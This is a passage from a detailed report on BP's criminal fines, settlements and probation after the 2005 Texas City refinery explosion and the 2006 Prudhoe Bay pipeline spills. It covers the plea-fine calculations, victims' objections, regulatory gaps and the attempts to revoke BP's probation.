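The victims called BP's position two-faced because the company wanted the benefit of a $50 million plea while denying that a court could have imposed that much after a trial. Rosenthal answered that a plea needs only a factual basis, which takes less evidence than a conviction. If she rejected the deal, BP could withdraw its plea and would no longer be bound by the agreed method of calculation.

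Other prosecutors had negotiated fines in much the same way. In 2005 Tyler Pipe agreed to pay $4.5 million for a Clean Air Act felony and for concealing a material fact from the EPA. The fine was based on an estimate of the company's savings, which rested on "multiple assumptions". The same year, Union Foundry agreed to pay $3.5 million after a conveyor belt crushed a maintenance worker. That fine was based on what a civil court might have awarded for his death. David Uhlmann, who ran the Justice Department's environmental crimes section at the time, later wrote that this approach might not have succeeded if the company had contested it.

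### What the victims proposed instead

Paul Cassell, a law professor who represented some of the victims without pay, put the true maximum fine at more than $2 billion in *Crime Victims' Right to Object to a Plea Agreement*, a post on the legal blog The Volokh Conspiracy. The victims suggested several ways the court could arrive at a larger fine.

| Basis | Gain or loss | Doubled | Why Rosenthal rejected it |
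|---|---|---|---|
| Refinery's profits in the 14 months before the explosion | $1 billion | $2 billion | The offence did not produce the profits |
| Savings from not complying across the refinery | $450 million | $900 million | The charge covered one unit, and many failings elsewhere were not crimes |
| $25 million for each of 29 units | $725 million | $1.45 billion | The units had different equipment and no proven equal savings |
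| BP's civil settlements | $1.6 billion | $3.2 billion | They included payments for suffering and punitive damages |
| A lawyer's estimate for over 2,000 injured people | Over $200 million | Over $400 million | It applied an average to people with very different injuries |
| Claimed losses of 28 victims | $102 million | $204 million | Records contradicted many of the claims |
| BP's workers' compensation payments | $21 million | $42 million | They left out future losses and came to less than $25 million |

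BP's profits were the weakest basis for calculating the fine. The victims argued that BP had kept unsafe units running to profit from high fuel prices. But BP closed the isomerization unit for good after the explosion, and the refinery's profits hardly changed. The refinery also kept making money while BP made safety improvements. Prosecutors added that the unit was among the least profitable on the site, so a fine based on its profits would have been smaller than $50 million.

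The two refinery-wide measures of savings had more merit. Rosenthal acknowledged that BP had neglected process safety throughout the refinery. She was right that BP had not necessarily saved $25 million on each of 29 different units, but prosecutors knew that it had spent $50 million on eleven more stacks and $33 million on the contractor facility. If the charge had covered the whole refinery, those two costs would have suggested a gain of $83 million and a fine of up to $166 million, before adding anything for the isomerization unit's own stack. Prosecutors would still have had to show that running the other stacks was part of a crime.

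The scope of the charge therefore greatly limited the fine. The victims argued that the charge covered the whole refinery, since the part about written procedures named no unit. Rosenthal read the charging document as a whole and found that all the criminal conduct it described took place in the isomerization unit. Prosecutors said they had not intended a broader charge. A judge may not reject a plea because she would have preferred a broader charge, and the victims did not ask her to reject it on that ground.

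### The 28 victims

To find out whether anyone could calculate the losses, Rosenthal invited the victims to submit figures for up to 50 people, including all 15 who died. They submitted figures for 28 people, including only four of the 15 who died, and claimed $102,122,228.88 in lost wages and medical costs.

BP and the prosecutors found errors throughout:

- One victim's claim gave past medical costs of about $1.26 million, twice the amount in the compensation records.
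- Another claimed almost $3.9 million for a month of care that had cost $521,367.
- A claim for $2.9 million in future wages assumed a salary of $88,000, but the victim's tax return showed $44,000.
- One claim put future lost wages at $4.6 million, against $1.8 million in the victims' own expert report. Even the lower figure assumed that he would never work again, and he had gone back after a month at a higher salary.
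- Six others with claims of between about $735,000 and $1.65 million each had also returned to work on better pay.

Lawyers in the civil cases had prepared many of the estimates for settlement talks. Some estimates ignored the victim's age, so a person close to retirement appeared to have lost decades of wages.

Rosenthal concluded that sorting out such claims for hundreds or thousands of people would unduly complicate sentencing. The sample supports that conclusion, but it does not show that the losses were as low as $25 million, and she did not find that they were. BP had already paid 463 people $21 million in workers' compensation, a figure that excluded future losses. Adding the lost future earnings of those killed and the long-term care of the worst injured would very probably take the total past $25 million. The victims' lawyers argued that it was enough to show that part of the loss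 exceeded $25 million. A short list of well-documented claims might have tested this argument better than the 28 poorly documented ones, although the dispute over causation would have remained.

### What a trial might have produced

Later cases support the prosecutors' warning that a trial might yield a fine of only $500,000. Without those cases, there would be good reason to be wary of the warning, because prosecutors defending a plea bargain have a motive to emphasize the weaknesses of their own case, and here they sided with BP on most of the disputed points.

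In June 2007 a jury convicted two CITGO companies of two Clean Air Act felonies each, for running refinery equipment without emission controls. The default maximum fine was $500,000 per company per count, or $2 million in total, according to the court in *United States v. Citgo*. Prosecutors estimated that CITGO had gained $1 billion and wanted the right to seek a fine of twice that. The Center for Public Integrity's *Poisoned Places* reports that, after sentencing had been delayed for almost seven years, the judge refused to call a jury to determine the profits because it would "unduly prolong" the process, and fined CITGO about $2 million.

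The case of Pacific Gas & Electric (PG&E), a California utility, is closer to BP's. One of its gas pipelines exploded in San Bruno in September 2010 and killed eight people. Prosecutors sought a fine of up to $562 million under the Alternative Fines Act. The judge threw out the figure based on losses because it would be too complicated to prove, and prosecutors later dropped the one based on gain, according to the National Law Review's *U.S. Drops $562 Million Alternative Fines Act Allegation Against PG&E* (2016). KQED's *Prosecutors Dramatically Slash Potential Fines in PG&E Case* reports that they did so while the jury was deliberating and gave no reason. The jury convicted PG&E of six felonies. The judge imposed the maximum fine for each, a total of $3 million, according to the Justice Department's *PG&E Ordered To Develop Compliance And Ethics Program*.

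BP therefore paid more than 16 times as much for one felony as PG&E paid for six, because BP had agreed to a figure. Rosenthal listed many victims, disputed causes and disputed future losses as reasons courts invoke the Act's exception. A large industrial accident usually involves all three, so the higher limit is hardest to use when losses are greatest.

It is less clear why BP accepted a fine so far above the default. The company may have wanted to avoid a trial about the deaths, and the agreement also protected it from some further charges.

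Sending the parties back to negotiate could have raised or lowered the fine. In April 1991 a judge in Alaska rejected Exxon's plea bargain over the *Exxon Valdez* oil spill because he thought a $100 million fine was too low to deter. Six months later he accepted a deal with a $150 million fine, of which $125 million was forgiven in recognition of Exxon's clean-up work. Exxon paid the remaining $25 million, plus $100 million in restitution.

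### A company with no criminal history

BP Products told the court that it had no criminal history. This was legally correct because the felony conviction over the Endicott waste, by then more than seven years old, belonged to BP Exploration (Alaska). BP Products did acknowledge that affiliates had committed crimes.

The victims at first asked the court to consider the whole BP group's record. They counted at least nine fines for safety violations by BP companies worldwide, five of them involving death or injury, along with at least 14 environmental crimes and five frauds. They later conceded that prosecutors had properly charged only BP Products and stopped asking Rosenthal to weigh its affiliates' conduct, so she never had to decide whether a court could count an affiliate's record. She did consider BP Products' own history of poor process safety, including OSHA's $2.4 million fine at the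 Ohio refinery.

Giving BP's wider record more weight would probably not have changed the $50 million fine. The Alternative Fines Act limits a fine according to the gain or loss from the offense, and the limit does not rise with repeat convictions. Prosecutors believed the fine was already at that limit. BP's record could have made more difference earlier, when prosecutors were deciding whom to charge and how broadly.

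Prosecutors did not charge the parent company in London, although two investigations had traced some of the refinery's problems to the parent's budget cuts. The investigations were by the US Chemical Safety Board, which studies the causes of industrial accidents, and a panel that BP had set up under James Baker, a former US secretary of state. The victims objected that the parent had not been charged, but withdrew the objection because prosecutors decide whom to charge.

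The plea agreement nevertheless protected the parent and the affiliates as well as BP Products. The government promised not to prosecute any of them for other offences connected with the explosion if it already knew of the offence and had the evidence. The promise did not cover individuals or anything the companies did after the explosion.

### The victims' right to confer

The Crime Victims' Rights Act gives victims a "reasonable right to confer" with prosecutors. On 18 October 2007, six days before the plea agreement was signed, the government secretly asked a judge for permission not to tell the victims about the agreement until afterwards. It said there were too many victims to consult and that publicity could damage the negotiations. The judge agreed the same day.

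Twelve victims took the matter to the Fifth Circuit, a federal appeals court. In *In re Dean* (2008), three judges held that the government had violated the Act. By the court's count there were fewer than 200 victims, and the government could easily have reached them all. The judges still refused to block the plea, because the victims had since had a chance to be heard (134 filed statements and ten spoke at a hearing) and the judges trusted Rosenthal to consider their objections. The victims also tried the US Supreme Court without success, according to the Southeast Texas Record's *Federal judge approves BP plea agreement for Texas City blast*.

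Rosenthal later found no reason to think that earlier consultation would have changed the deal. The victims' lawyers had been giving prosecutors documents and expert opinions since well before it, so the government already knew most of what they would have said. That inference is fair for the evidence but weaker for the bargaining, since victims have less influence once the two sides have reached a tentative deal, as the Fifth Circuit acknowledged. The most promising way to get a larger fine was a wider charge, which only prosecutors could have brought.

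### The settlements and the required work

Rosenthal also considered what else the explosion had cost BP. The company had paid more than $1.6 billion, or 32 times the criminal fine, to settle about 4,000 civil claims. It had also paid almost $21.7 million in fines to OSHA and the Texas environmental commission, and expected to spend $265 million on work the two agencies required. She wrote that these sums "may be considered" in deciding whether the fine was adequate. The deterrent effect she mentioned came from the probation terms, which made the required work a condition of the sentence.

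The civil settlements gave BP a reason to prevent another explosion, since it owed the money only because of the first one. But they were compensation, and BP would have faced those claims even without a prosecution. Rosenthal had written that a fine is not meant to compensate victims or pay for safety improvements, which is hard to reconcile with her counting both when she judged whether the fine was large enough. In 2007 a judge in Virginia had similarly accepted a $500,000 fine against the drug company Purdue Frederick, partly because the company faced more than $600 million in other payments.

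The $265 million is much weaker support. Only $15 million of it was for the OSHA settlement. The other $250 million was BP's estimate of the cost of complying with a Texas order on the refinery's flares. The state had begun investigating the refinery's excess emissions before the explosion, and BP had agreed to the order in May 2006, well over a year before the plea. BP was therefore already legally required to do all of this work, though the plea added the threat of a new sentence if it failed to.

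The estimate also turned out to be far too low. BP had carried out about $1.4 billion of corrective work at Texas City by September 2010, according to the Justice Department's *BP Products to Pay Largest Single-facility Clean Air Act Penalty*, though it is not clear how much of that work the settlements required.

Civil liability is also a limited deterrent, because a company pays only after it has harmed someone who can claim. BP ran many of the same risks at Texas City for years before the March 2005 explosion. In March 2004, a corroded pipe burst in another unit and caused a fire that burned for several hours, while people nearby had to shelter indoors. In September 2010, BP agreed to a federal Clean Air Act penalty for that fire as part of a $15 million settlement that also covered a second fire and a leak.

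## The Prudhoe Bay pipeline spills and their penalties

A year after the Texas City explosion, BP's Alaskan subsidiary spilled oil from a corroded pipeline at Prudhoe Bay, and a second pipeline leaked five months later. Both were oil transit lines, which carried processed crude from the field's plants to the start of the Trans-Alaska Pipeline. They made up only 16 of the 1,273 miles of pipeline that BP managed at Prudhoe Bay. Consultants BP hired after the spills concluded that the company had treated these lines as an afterthought (Loy, 2007, *Savings undercut pipeline upkeep*).

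### How the pipelines failed

BP thought the transit lines were safe from internal corrosion because they were supposed to carry oil with the water already removed, and none had failed in the field's 29 years. But as production declined, oil moved through the pipes more slowly, and more of it was viscous oil that carried sediment. Water and sediment settled at the bottom.

Investigators later found about six inches of sediment in a section of the western line, which was 34 inches across, according to WaterTech Online's *British Petroleum Exploration (Alaska) pleads guilty to violation of Clean Water Act*. Acid-producing bacteria can thrive under such a layer because it shelters them from the moving oil and from corrosion inhibitor, the chemicals that companies add to protect the steel. BP also suspected that too little inhibitor had reached the line. It had injected inhibitor further upstream,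 but for a long period it had injected none at Gathering Center 2, the plant where the leaking section began, according to PHMSA's *Amendment No.1 to Corrective Action Order* (2006).

Pipeline companies guard against this with "pigs", devices that travel inside a pipe. Cleaning pigs push out sediment, and smart pigs check for corrosion. BP had last inspected the western line internally in 1998, according to *BP Alaska North Slope Pipeline Shutdowns*, a study for Congress (Parfomak, 2007). On the eastern line, the previous operator, ARCO, had stopped cleaning in 1992 because deposits were clogging strainers at the entrance to the Trans-Alaska Pipeline. "In retrospect, we should have pigged these lines," Steve Marshall, the head of BP's Alaskan subsidiary, told a House committee in September 2006 (reported by Tong, 2006, for the radio programme Marketplace).

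A BP worker found the first leak on 2 March 2006. The oil had spread over two acres of tundra, and the Justice Department estimated that it had probably been leaking for about five days. PHMSA, the federal pipeline regulator, noted the "ineffectiveness of the leak detection system" (D'Oro, 2006, *BP mulls options following federal order*). Early estimates put the spill at about 200,000 gallons, and the later official figure was 212,252 gallons (5,054 barrels). It was the largest oil spill ever on the North Slope.

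PHMSA then ordered BP to inspect its other transit lines. By August BP had found at least six leaks and 16 places where the pipe had lost at least 70% of its thickness. The eastern line spilled about 1,000 gallons, and on 6 August BP announced that it would shut down the whole field, which accounted for about 7.5% of US oil production. After reviewing new inspection data with regulators, BP kept the western half open. Production was almost back to normal by early December.

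### The warnings

BP had commissioned several reviews of its Alaskan operations before the spill, and ProPublica obtained copies. Soon after the Endicott case, workers complained that BP was letting safety equipment at Prudhoe Bay decay. In 2001 a panel of outside experts largely agreed and called the maintenance backlog "unacceptable". But its most pointed findings were about shutdown valves and gas and fire detectors, so it was only a general warning about the transit lines.

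The state gave a more specific warning in May 2002, when Alaskan regulators ordered BP to clear out sediment that could interfere with leak detection. They spent two years trying to make it comply. The $300,000 state fine for leak detection in June 2002 very probably arose from the same dispute. In 2006, a sediment-filled line leaked for days before anyone noticed. Robert Malone, the chairman of BP America, acknowledged in a letter to the House subcommittee that BP's managers had failed to tell Congress before the September 2006 hearing about a state order on leak detection in the transit lines.

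BP received at least three more warnings in 2004:

- The law firm Vinson & Elkins reported that corrosion was a major problem across the field. Workers told the firm that they felt pressure to skip pipeline cleaning and corrosion checks to save money. Some also alleged that colleagues had faked inspection data, but the firm did not investigate this fully and reached no conclusion.
- An internal technical audit told BP to revise its corrosion strategy, which dated from the late 1990s. BP did not substantially revise it until after the spills.
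- BP learned that corrosion was increasing in the line that later leaked, according to Process Instrumentation's *BP Fined $60 Mil. for Enviro. Violations*.

Vinson & Elkins also reported that Richard Woollam, BP's corrosion manager in Alaska, had an aggressive style and discouraged inspectors from reporting problems. BP transferred him to Houston. When Congress called him to testify in 2006, he invoked his right not to incriminate himself.

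Pressure on workers continued after the March spill. That August, Stuart Sneed, a contractor's technician, found a two-inch crack in a transit line and stopped other workers from grinding metal nearby. His supervisor reprimanded him, then asked colleagues for complaints that could justify firing him. Sneed lost his job two weeks later. Investigators working for BP confirmed his account of the crack and concluded that he was among the best at his work.

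### Whether cost cutting caused the spills

The consulting firm Booz Allen Hamilton reviewed the spills for BP and reported in March 2007. Carolyn Merritt, who chaired the Chemical Safety Board, told Congress how the firm's findings compared with those of her agency's Texas City investigation. According to *Testimony of Carolyn W. Merritt* (Merritt, 2007), the consultants had written that "Alaska was under severe budget pressure from BP". Senior managers set spending targets from above and earned bonuses based on cost and production. The only explicit safety target in their contracts was the rate of recordable injuries, which measures personal safety and could not reveal a corroding pipe. BP had also marked some audit findings as closed without doing the work.

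Merritt saw "striking similarities" with Texas City. But her agency had not investigated the spills, and she accepted the consultants' findings without verifying them.

Congressional investigators found emails about cutting corrosion work to stay within budget. *Statement of Congressman John D. Dingell, Chairman* (Dingell, 2007) describes one in which BP staff planned to stop injecting corrosion inhibitor at Gathering Centers 2 and 3 because the money had run out. That email concerned the produced-water system, a separate set of pipes for water that comes up with the oil, so it does not directly show why the western line failed. Malone said he did not know whether BP had carried out the plan. Other emails are more relevant to the failure because they discussed halting smart pigging.

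BP replied that its corrosion budget had grown. It told the Senate that it was spending $74 million on corrosion in 2006, 80% more than in 2001, even though the field was producing less oil. Malone argued that the corrosion team had trusted its methods too much and might not have spent extra money on the transit lines. Booz Allen partly supported him, concluding that larger budgets would not have prevented the leaks unless BP also changed how it managed corrosion. But congressional investigators said, in a letter reported by LawFuel (2007), that BP had planned to delete from Booz Allen's report a finding that cost pressure had led it to cancel internal inspections of the line that leaked in March.

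These accounts are compatible, because BP could spend more on corrosion across 1,273 miles of pipe while neglecting 16 miles that it thought were safe. Prosecutors estimated that BP saved $9 million over several years by not regularly cleaning and inspecting the two lines, according to CBS News' *BP Pleads Guilty To Environmental Crime*. That was about an eighth of the corrosion budget for 2006 alone. BP could have afforded the work, but cost pressure and overconfidence probably reinforced each other, since a team told to meet a budget had little reason to spend money on pipes that nobody was worried about.

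### The federal rules that did not apply

No federal pipeline rule required BP to clean or inspect these lines before the March spill. The main federal safety rules for oil pipelines, known as Part 195, exempted many "low-stress" lines, where internal pressure stresses the steel to less than 20% of its rated strength. Regulators had long considered such lines unlikely to fail and not very dangerous if they did.

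A large spill from a low-stress line in New York in 1990 changed that view somewhat. In 1992 Congress barred the regulator from exempting a line solely because it was low-stress. The regulator decided that covering every low-stress line would cost more than it was worth, so in 1994 it extended the rules only to those that carried highly volatile liquids, lay outside rural areas, or ran offshore or through commercial waterways. BP's transit lines met none of these conditions.

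The exemption mattered because the rules for other pipelines had become much stricter. From 2001, most companies with at least 500 miles of regulated oil pipeline had to run programmes to assess and repair lines near cities, drinking water and sensitive habitats. If those rules had applied to the transit lines, PHMSA could have cited BP for missing an inspection, years before any oil escaped. It might still not have noticed the lapse, since it had 88 inspectors nationwide, none of them based in Alaska.

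Other laws did apply. The Clean Water Act prohibited the spills and required BP to have spill prevention plans, and state rules covered leak detection. PHMSA could also order repairs to any pipeline it found hazardous, even one exempt from Part 195, and it used this power 13 days after BP discovered the first spill. In December 2006 Congress required PHMSA to write rules for low-stress lines by the end of 2007.

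### The 2007 sentence

On 29 November 2007 BP Exploration (Alaska) pleaded guilty to one misdemeanour under the Clean Water Act, for negligently discharging oil in the March spill. Prosecutors did not charge it over the August spill because it had responded at once and cooperated with the investigation. The $20 million that BP had to pay consisted of:

- a $12 million criminal fine
- $4 million to the National Fish and Wildlife Foundation, for research on the Arctic environment of the North Slope
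- $4 million in restitution to the state of Alaska

In a memorandum to the court, prosecutors blamed cost cutting for the poor maintenance. They said BP had known that more sediment-heavy oil was flowing through the lines, according to Convenience Store News, which cited Reuters. The judge told BP to place "a little less emphasis on profit".

The fine was not much larger than the $9 million BP had saved. Under the Alternative Fines Act, a fine based on that saving could have reached $18 million. Prosecutors could in theory have sought a larger fine based on other people's losses from the shutdown, but they would have faced the same problems of proof as in the Texas City case.

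The court also put BP on probation for three years. BP could shorten this by making significant progress on replacing the lines, carrying out a plan to keep its pipelines sound and improving leak detection. Replacing the lines required little that BP was not already doing. It had finished 8 of the 16 miles of new pipe by the end of April 2007, seven months before the plea (Snow, 2007, *US House cites similar problems with BP pipeline, refinery*). The other two goals could have made more difference, because they addressed the failings that had let corrosion go unnoticed and a leak run for days.

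### The dispute over the criminal inquiry

Scott West, the EPA agent who led the criminal investigation of the March spill, says the Justice Department ended it too early. He told Truthout that he had begun collecting evidence against BP's top executives and needed about two more years (*BP Will “Kill Again,” Former EPA Officials, Attorney Warn*). He believed he would have found enough to convict the company and "very senior officials" of felonies. West retired in late 2008 and went public with his complaint.

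Truthout printed no reply from the Justice Department. In 2007, prosecutors had described a substantial inquiry involving millions of company documents and interviews with scores of North Slope workers. An inquiry of that size could still have ended before it reached the executives, so the prosecutors' description does not rebut West's claim.

West knew the evidence better than almost anyone outside the Justice Department. Prosecutors settled the case at the same time as the Texas City and propane cases, and a wish to resolve all three together might explain the timing, though it would not show that they acted improperly. But West was predicting evidence he had not yet found. A negligent spill is a misdemeanour under the Clean Water Act, while a felony generally requires a knowing violation. BP's awareness of increased corrosion in 2004 was a promising lead, but it is far from proof that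 executives knew the pipe would leak.

EPA described the 2011 civil penalty for the spills as one for gross negligence, which is worse than the ordinary negligence in the earlier criminal charge. This lends some support to West's complaint, but gross negligence is still not a knowing violation. His claim that he was stopped early is more credible than his claim about the convictions he would have won.

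### The regulator's order

PHMSA's order of 15 March 2006 required BP to clean and inspect the transit lines, repair the defects and review its leak detection. BP could face penalties of up to $100,000 per violation per day if it did not comply.

The work was difficult because sludge had built up over years without cleaning. A pig would push it into the Trans-Alaska Pipeline, where the strainers at the first pumping station held only about a barrel. BP had no place of its own to store large amounts of sludge. The pumping station had two 210,000-barrel storage tanks, with spare room expected from August, but by July BP had not arranged to use them. BP had also left about 17,000 barrels of oil in the section that failed in March, more than three times the amount spilled. PHMSA warned that this section might still be corroding. On 20 July it found that BP had "failed to meet its continuing responsibility"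 to pursue every available option, and ordered the company to plan for removing the oil by 22 August.

The eastern line leaked less than three weeks later. PHMSA amended the order a second time that month, adding testing requirements and repair deadlines, and a third time in April 2007. It did not collect daily fines while the work was late. It referred the case to the Justice Department, which sued BP on 31 March 2009, three years after the order. The U.S. Department of Justice's *United States Files Civil Lawsuit Against BP Exploration for Oil Spills* (2009) lists late compliance with PHMSA's order among the claims, along with the spills, inadequate spill prevention plans and careless removal of asbestos from pipes.

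BP admitted missing some deadlines but pleaded "duress and impossibility", according to Loy (2009), in *BP raps EPA in lawsuit*. It argued that:

- the design of the pipelines made the work practically impossible in the time allowed
- orders from federal and state authorities to preserve the pipes as evidence had got in the way
- the discovery of possible asbestos had caused delays
- PHMSA had issued its orders without proper notice or a hearing

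The argument about evidence has some merit, because the government could not reasonably demand that BP clean out a pipe and also leave it untouched. The argument about design is weaker, because BP had operated the lines for years without making sure that it could clean them. As for the hearing, the law allowed PHMSA to issue an urgent order first and hear objections afterwards. No court ruled on any of these arguments, because the case settled.

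### The 2011 settlement

BP and the federal government announced their settlement on 3 May 2011. BP agreed to pay a $25 million civil penalty, more than five years after the first spill and just over a year after the Gulf blowout.

Of this, $20.05 million was for the two spills and the inadequate spill prevention plans, $4.5 million was for violations of pipeline safety law, and the remaining $450,000 was presumably for the asbestos. The $4.5 million equals the maximum daily penalty for a single violation over 45 days, which is a small penalty for an order that, according to the government, BP had violated repeatedly.

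The part of the penalty for the spills was much closer to the legal limit. BP had accepted that it could owe up to $1,100 for each barrel from the March spill, or about $5.6 million. The limit for gross negligence was $4,300 a barrel, or about $21.7 million. The government called the penalty the largest per barrel for any oil spill up to then. BP objected that the agreement contained no per-barrel penalty, and it admitted no liability in the consent decree. The US attorney for Alaska said that BP "admits that it cut corners", but she must have been referring to the earlier guilty plea or going beyond the text of the decree.

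BP also had to spend an estimated $60 million over three years inspecting and maintaining 1,600 miles of pipeline on the North Slope. The settlement closed the gap in the federal rules for the transit lines by making BP run them under the full Part 195 rules, as if they were high-stress lines, sooner than the law would have required. According to Loy (2011), in *BP, feds settle*, an independent contractor who had never worked for BP would check compliance, with access to the company's data, staff and sites. These terms directly addressed the failures of 2006, but by then BP had already replaced the pipes that leaked.

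Replacing those pipes cost far more than either penalty. The U.S. Department of Justice's *BP Exploration Alaska to Pay $25 Million Penalty for Alaskan North Slope* puts the cost at about $200 million, while BP described the new system as a $500 million project. Even the lower figure is more than 20 times what BP saved by not cleaning and inspecting the lines. BP would therefore have had a strong financial reason to maintain the lines even before any fine, if its managers had recognised the risk.

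### Alaska's lawsuit

Alaska sued BP on the same day as the federal government, and its claim was potentially much larger. It sought about $1.7 million in fines for the spilled oil, at $8 a gallon, and the fines could quadruple if a court found gross negligence. Most of the money at stake was in lost taxes and royalties. Alaska estimated that the spills and shutdown had cost it revenue on 35 million barrels of production between 2006 and 2008, when oil prices reached record highs (Lidji, 2009, *State and feds sue BP over oil spills*). BP could presumably still pump much of that oil later, so some of the revenue was delayed rather than lost.

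A lawyer for the state said the damages could exceed $1 billion. BP fought this case much harder than the federal one, and the case was still heading for trial in May 2011. BP had not yet paid the state any damages when the Gulf well blew out.

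## Probation and the attempts to revoke it

When the Gulf well blew out, two BP subsidiaries were on probation, BP Products for the Texas City explosion and BP Exploration (Alaska) for the Prudhoe Bay spill. Probation was the closest thing to a graduated sanction then in force, because a court could punish a company again for the old crime if it broke the terms of its probation. The government had grounds to seek revocation against both subsidiaries, but no court revoked either probation.

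### How corporate probation works

A court cannot jail a convicted company, so its main choices under the U.S. Code (2011) are a fine, probation or both. The law requires a company on probation to pay its fine and commit no further crimes, and the court can add other conditions. A probation officer, who works for the court and not for the prosecutors, supervises the company and can ask the judge to act if the company breaches a condition.

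Proving a breach of probation takes less evidence than winning a new conviction. The judge decides without a jury and, as Rosenthal explained in her Texas City opinion, need only be "reasonably satisfied" on the balance of the evidence that the company did not meet the conditions of its probation. One breach is enough for the judge to act. Under the U.S. Code's *Revocation of probation* (2021), the judge can leave the probation as it is, lengthen it, tighten its terms, or revoke it and sentence the company again for the original crime. Federal sentencing guidelines also let a court appoint a trustee to oversee a company that keeps breaking its conditions.

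For a company, revocation mostly means another fine and more supervision. In Alaska, a prosecutor told the court that BP could face a fine of up to $12 million and five more years of probation (Bluemink, 2010, *BP pleads not guilty in federal court*). That maximum equalled the criminal fine BP had paid in 2007 and was a small fraction of what it had spent replacing the corroded pipelines.

At Texas City, a second fine was an even weaker threat because a new sentence would still have been for the 2005 explosion, and prosecutors thought $50 million was already the most the law would allow. Losing the protection of its plea agreement was a greater threat to BP. ISHN's *Despite earlier warnings, Justice Dept. won't revoke BP's probation* (2010), citing the Houston Chronicle, reported that revocation would have exposed the company to further prosecution.

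### The terms in force in April 2010

| | Texas City probation | Alaska probation |
|---|---|---|
| Company | BP Products North America | BP Exploration (Alaska) |
| Original crime | Clean Air Act felony | Clean Water Act misdemeanour |
| Term | 12 March 2009 to 12 March 2012 | 29 November 2007 to late November 2010 |
| Special conditions | Comply with OSHA's 2005 settlement and the 2006 Texas order on flares | Make progress on new transit lines, pipeline upkeep and leak detection |
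| How the term could change | Up to five years if the flare work was unfinished | Release after one year if BP met its goals |
| Time left on 20 April 2010 | Almost 23 months | About seven months |

Mary Frances Barnes, BP's probation officer in Alaska, told the court that the company had failed to meet the goals for early release from probation, according to Truthout's *BP’s Probation Officer Petitions Federal Judge to Revoke Company’s Probation*. BP's spokesman said the company had met all the terms of its plea. Both statements could be true, since missing the early-release goals was not one of the breaches that Barnes alleged. But pipeline upkeep was still a problem almost three years into the probation. ProPublica obtained an internal BP document from October 2010 that gave at least 148 Alaskan pipelines an "F-rank" for corrosion. BP replied that a line could keep that rank for some time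 if its condition was stable.

Neither probation set requirements for BP's drilling in the Gulf. Both banned new crimes, but only by the company that had been convicted. BP Exploration & Production, which was drilling the well, was a different company, so a crime by it alone on the Deepwater Horizon would not have violated either probation. It had no conviction over the disaster until January 2013, when a judge accepted its guilty plea in the Justice Department's *United States v. BP Exploration and Production, Inc*.

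Prosecutors had written broader terms before. The Endicott probation of 2000 required BP's Alaskan subsidiary to set up an environmental management system that covered drilling in the Gulf. The two deals of 2007 followed much more harmful events, but their special conditions covered only the refinery and the North Slope.

### The request for an independent monitor

The victims of the Texas City explosion doubted that OSHA would hold BP to its conditions. They asked Rosenthal for a court-appointed monitor with "no fiduciary or administrative loyalties to BP", and for a promise from the parent company to pay for the safety work. One of their lawyers said government agencies were often short of staff and money. BP said a monitor would only duplicate OSHA's oversight.

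Rosenthal refused to reject the plea for lack of a monitor. Her reasons were that:

- OSHA kept all its ordinary powers, and an appeals court order already let it pursue BP for contempt. Probation added the threat of revocation.
- OSHA and the Texas environmental commission had the necessary expertise, and OSHA appeared diligent. Prosecutors planned to confer with both agencies every month.
- The court would still have to assess a monitor's findings and settle technical disputes between the monitor and BP, which it was ill-equipped to do.
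- If BP broke its conditions later, the court could appoint a monitor then.

The judge could not have added a monitor to the agreed sentence anyway; she could only have rejected the whole plea agreement. She said that BP Products had to comply whether or not its parent company paid, and that a lack of funds would be no excuse.

Her confidence in the existing oversight looked misplaced within eight months, when OSHA alleged 270 failures to comply. Her worry about technical disputes was reasonable, but other authorities found such disputes manageable. OSHA's 2010 agreement relied on independent experts to verify BP's work. After pleading guilty, the Gulf subsidiary faced five years of probation and two monitors, one for safety and one for ethics, according to Claims Journal's *Judge Okays BP Plea, $4B Penalty in Gulf Oil Spill* (2013).

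A monitor appointed in March 2009 would hardly have found the unfinished work sooner than OSHA, which began its comprehensive inspection that May. But a monitor reporting to the court could have taken the problem directly to the judge. Without one, it was largely up to the Justice Department whether to ask her to act.

### The Texas City decision of September 2010

OSHA told the Justice Department in July 2009, four months into the probation, that BP was not meeting the 2005 settlement. In January 2010, after OSHA issued its citations, the department warned BP that it might seek to revoke or extend the probation unless BP satisfied OSHA. Truthout's *DOJ Refuses to Revoke BP’s Probation Over Safety Violations* quotes the letters to Rosenthal that report this. The department then waited to see whether BP and OSHA could settle, and was still waiting when the Gulf well blew out three months later.

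On 2 July 2010 David Perry, a lawyer for the victims, asked the department in writing to move promptly to revoke BP's probation. Another of the victims' lawyers, Brent Coon, said that Daniel Dooher, the prosecutor handling the case, wanted to see the outcome of a review commission hearing on the citations that August. BP and OSHA settled about a week before the hearing. On 24 August Dooher asked the lawyers whether the settlement had changed their minds. Coon said it had not, because BP's agreement to pay another $50 million strengthened the case that it had broken the conditions of its probation.

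On 8 September Dooher told Rosenthal that the department was not seeking revocation or an extension "at this time". BP had paid the fine and signed a new agreement, which moved the deadline for the 2005 settlement to 12 March 2012, the day the probation was due to end. The department considered the new agreement's terms conditions of probation too, and BP accepted this. Dooher wrote that the department had held off earlier in the interest of "judicial economy", meaning it hoped to spare the court a dispute that BP and OSHA might resolve themselves.

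Truthout objected that Rosenthal's judgment gave BP until the end of its probation to comply only with the flare order, not with the OSHA settlement. That is a fair reading of the judgment, but the department had taken the same position before 2010. At a hearing in February 2008, prosecutors told Rosenthal that BP would have three years from her acceptance of the plea to finish everything under the OSHA settlement. On that view, BP still had time left in September 2009, when OSHA declared it late.

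Rosenthal's opinion would also have helped BP at a revocation hearing, because she had let stand a repair timetable that ran past the end of the probation. The breach was less clear than Perry said, even on the lower standard of proof.

OSHA's 439 citations for new willful violations might also have been grounds for revoking probation, since the same facts might have amounted to a new felony under EPA's rules. But BP was contesting those citations, and OSHA later withdrew about a quarter of them. ISHN noted that a 40-day release of toxic chemicals from the refinery in 2010 was also unresolved when the department made its decision.

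The decision not to seek an extension is harder to defend. Some repair deadlines in the new agreement fell after the probation was due to end in March 2012, so it could not be used to enforce them. As part of the August agreement, in which BP was already conceding a lot, the department could have asked to extend the probation by two years to March 2014, the legal maximum of five years. An unnamed Justice Department official told Truthout that prosecutors were under pressure to settle corporate cases quickly, but that is weak evidence about this case.

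### The frozen pipeline at Lisburne

BP Exploration (Alaska) also ran the Lisburne field, next to Prudhoe Bay. Two parallel pipelines, 18 and 24 inches across, carried a warm mixture of oil, water and gas from one drilling site to the Lisburne Production Center. In late May 2009 the flow in the smaller line slowed or stopped, according to Loy's *BP Alaska accused of probation violation*. The plant's output did not reveal the problem, because the larger line kept delivering all the oil operators expected.

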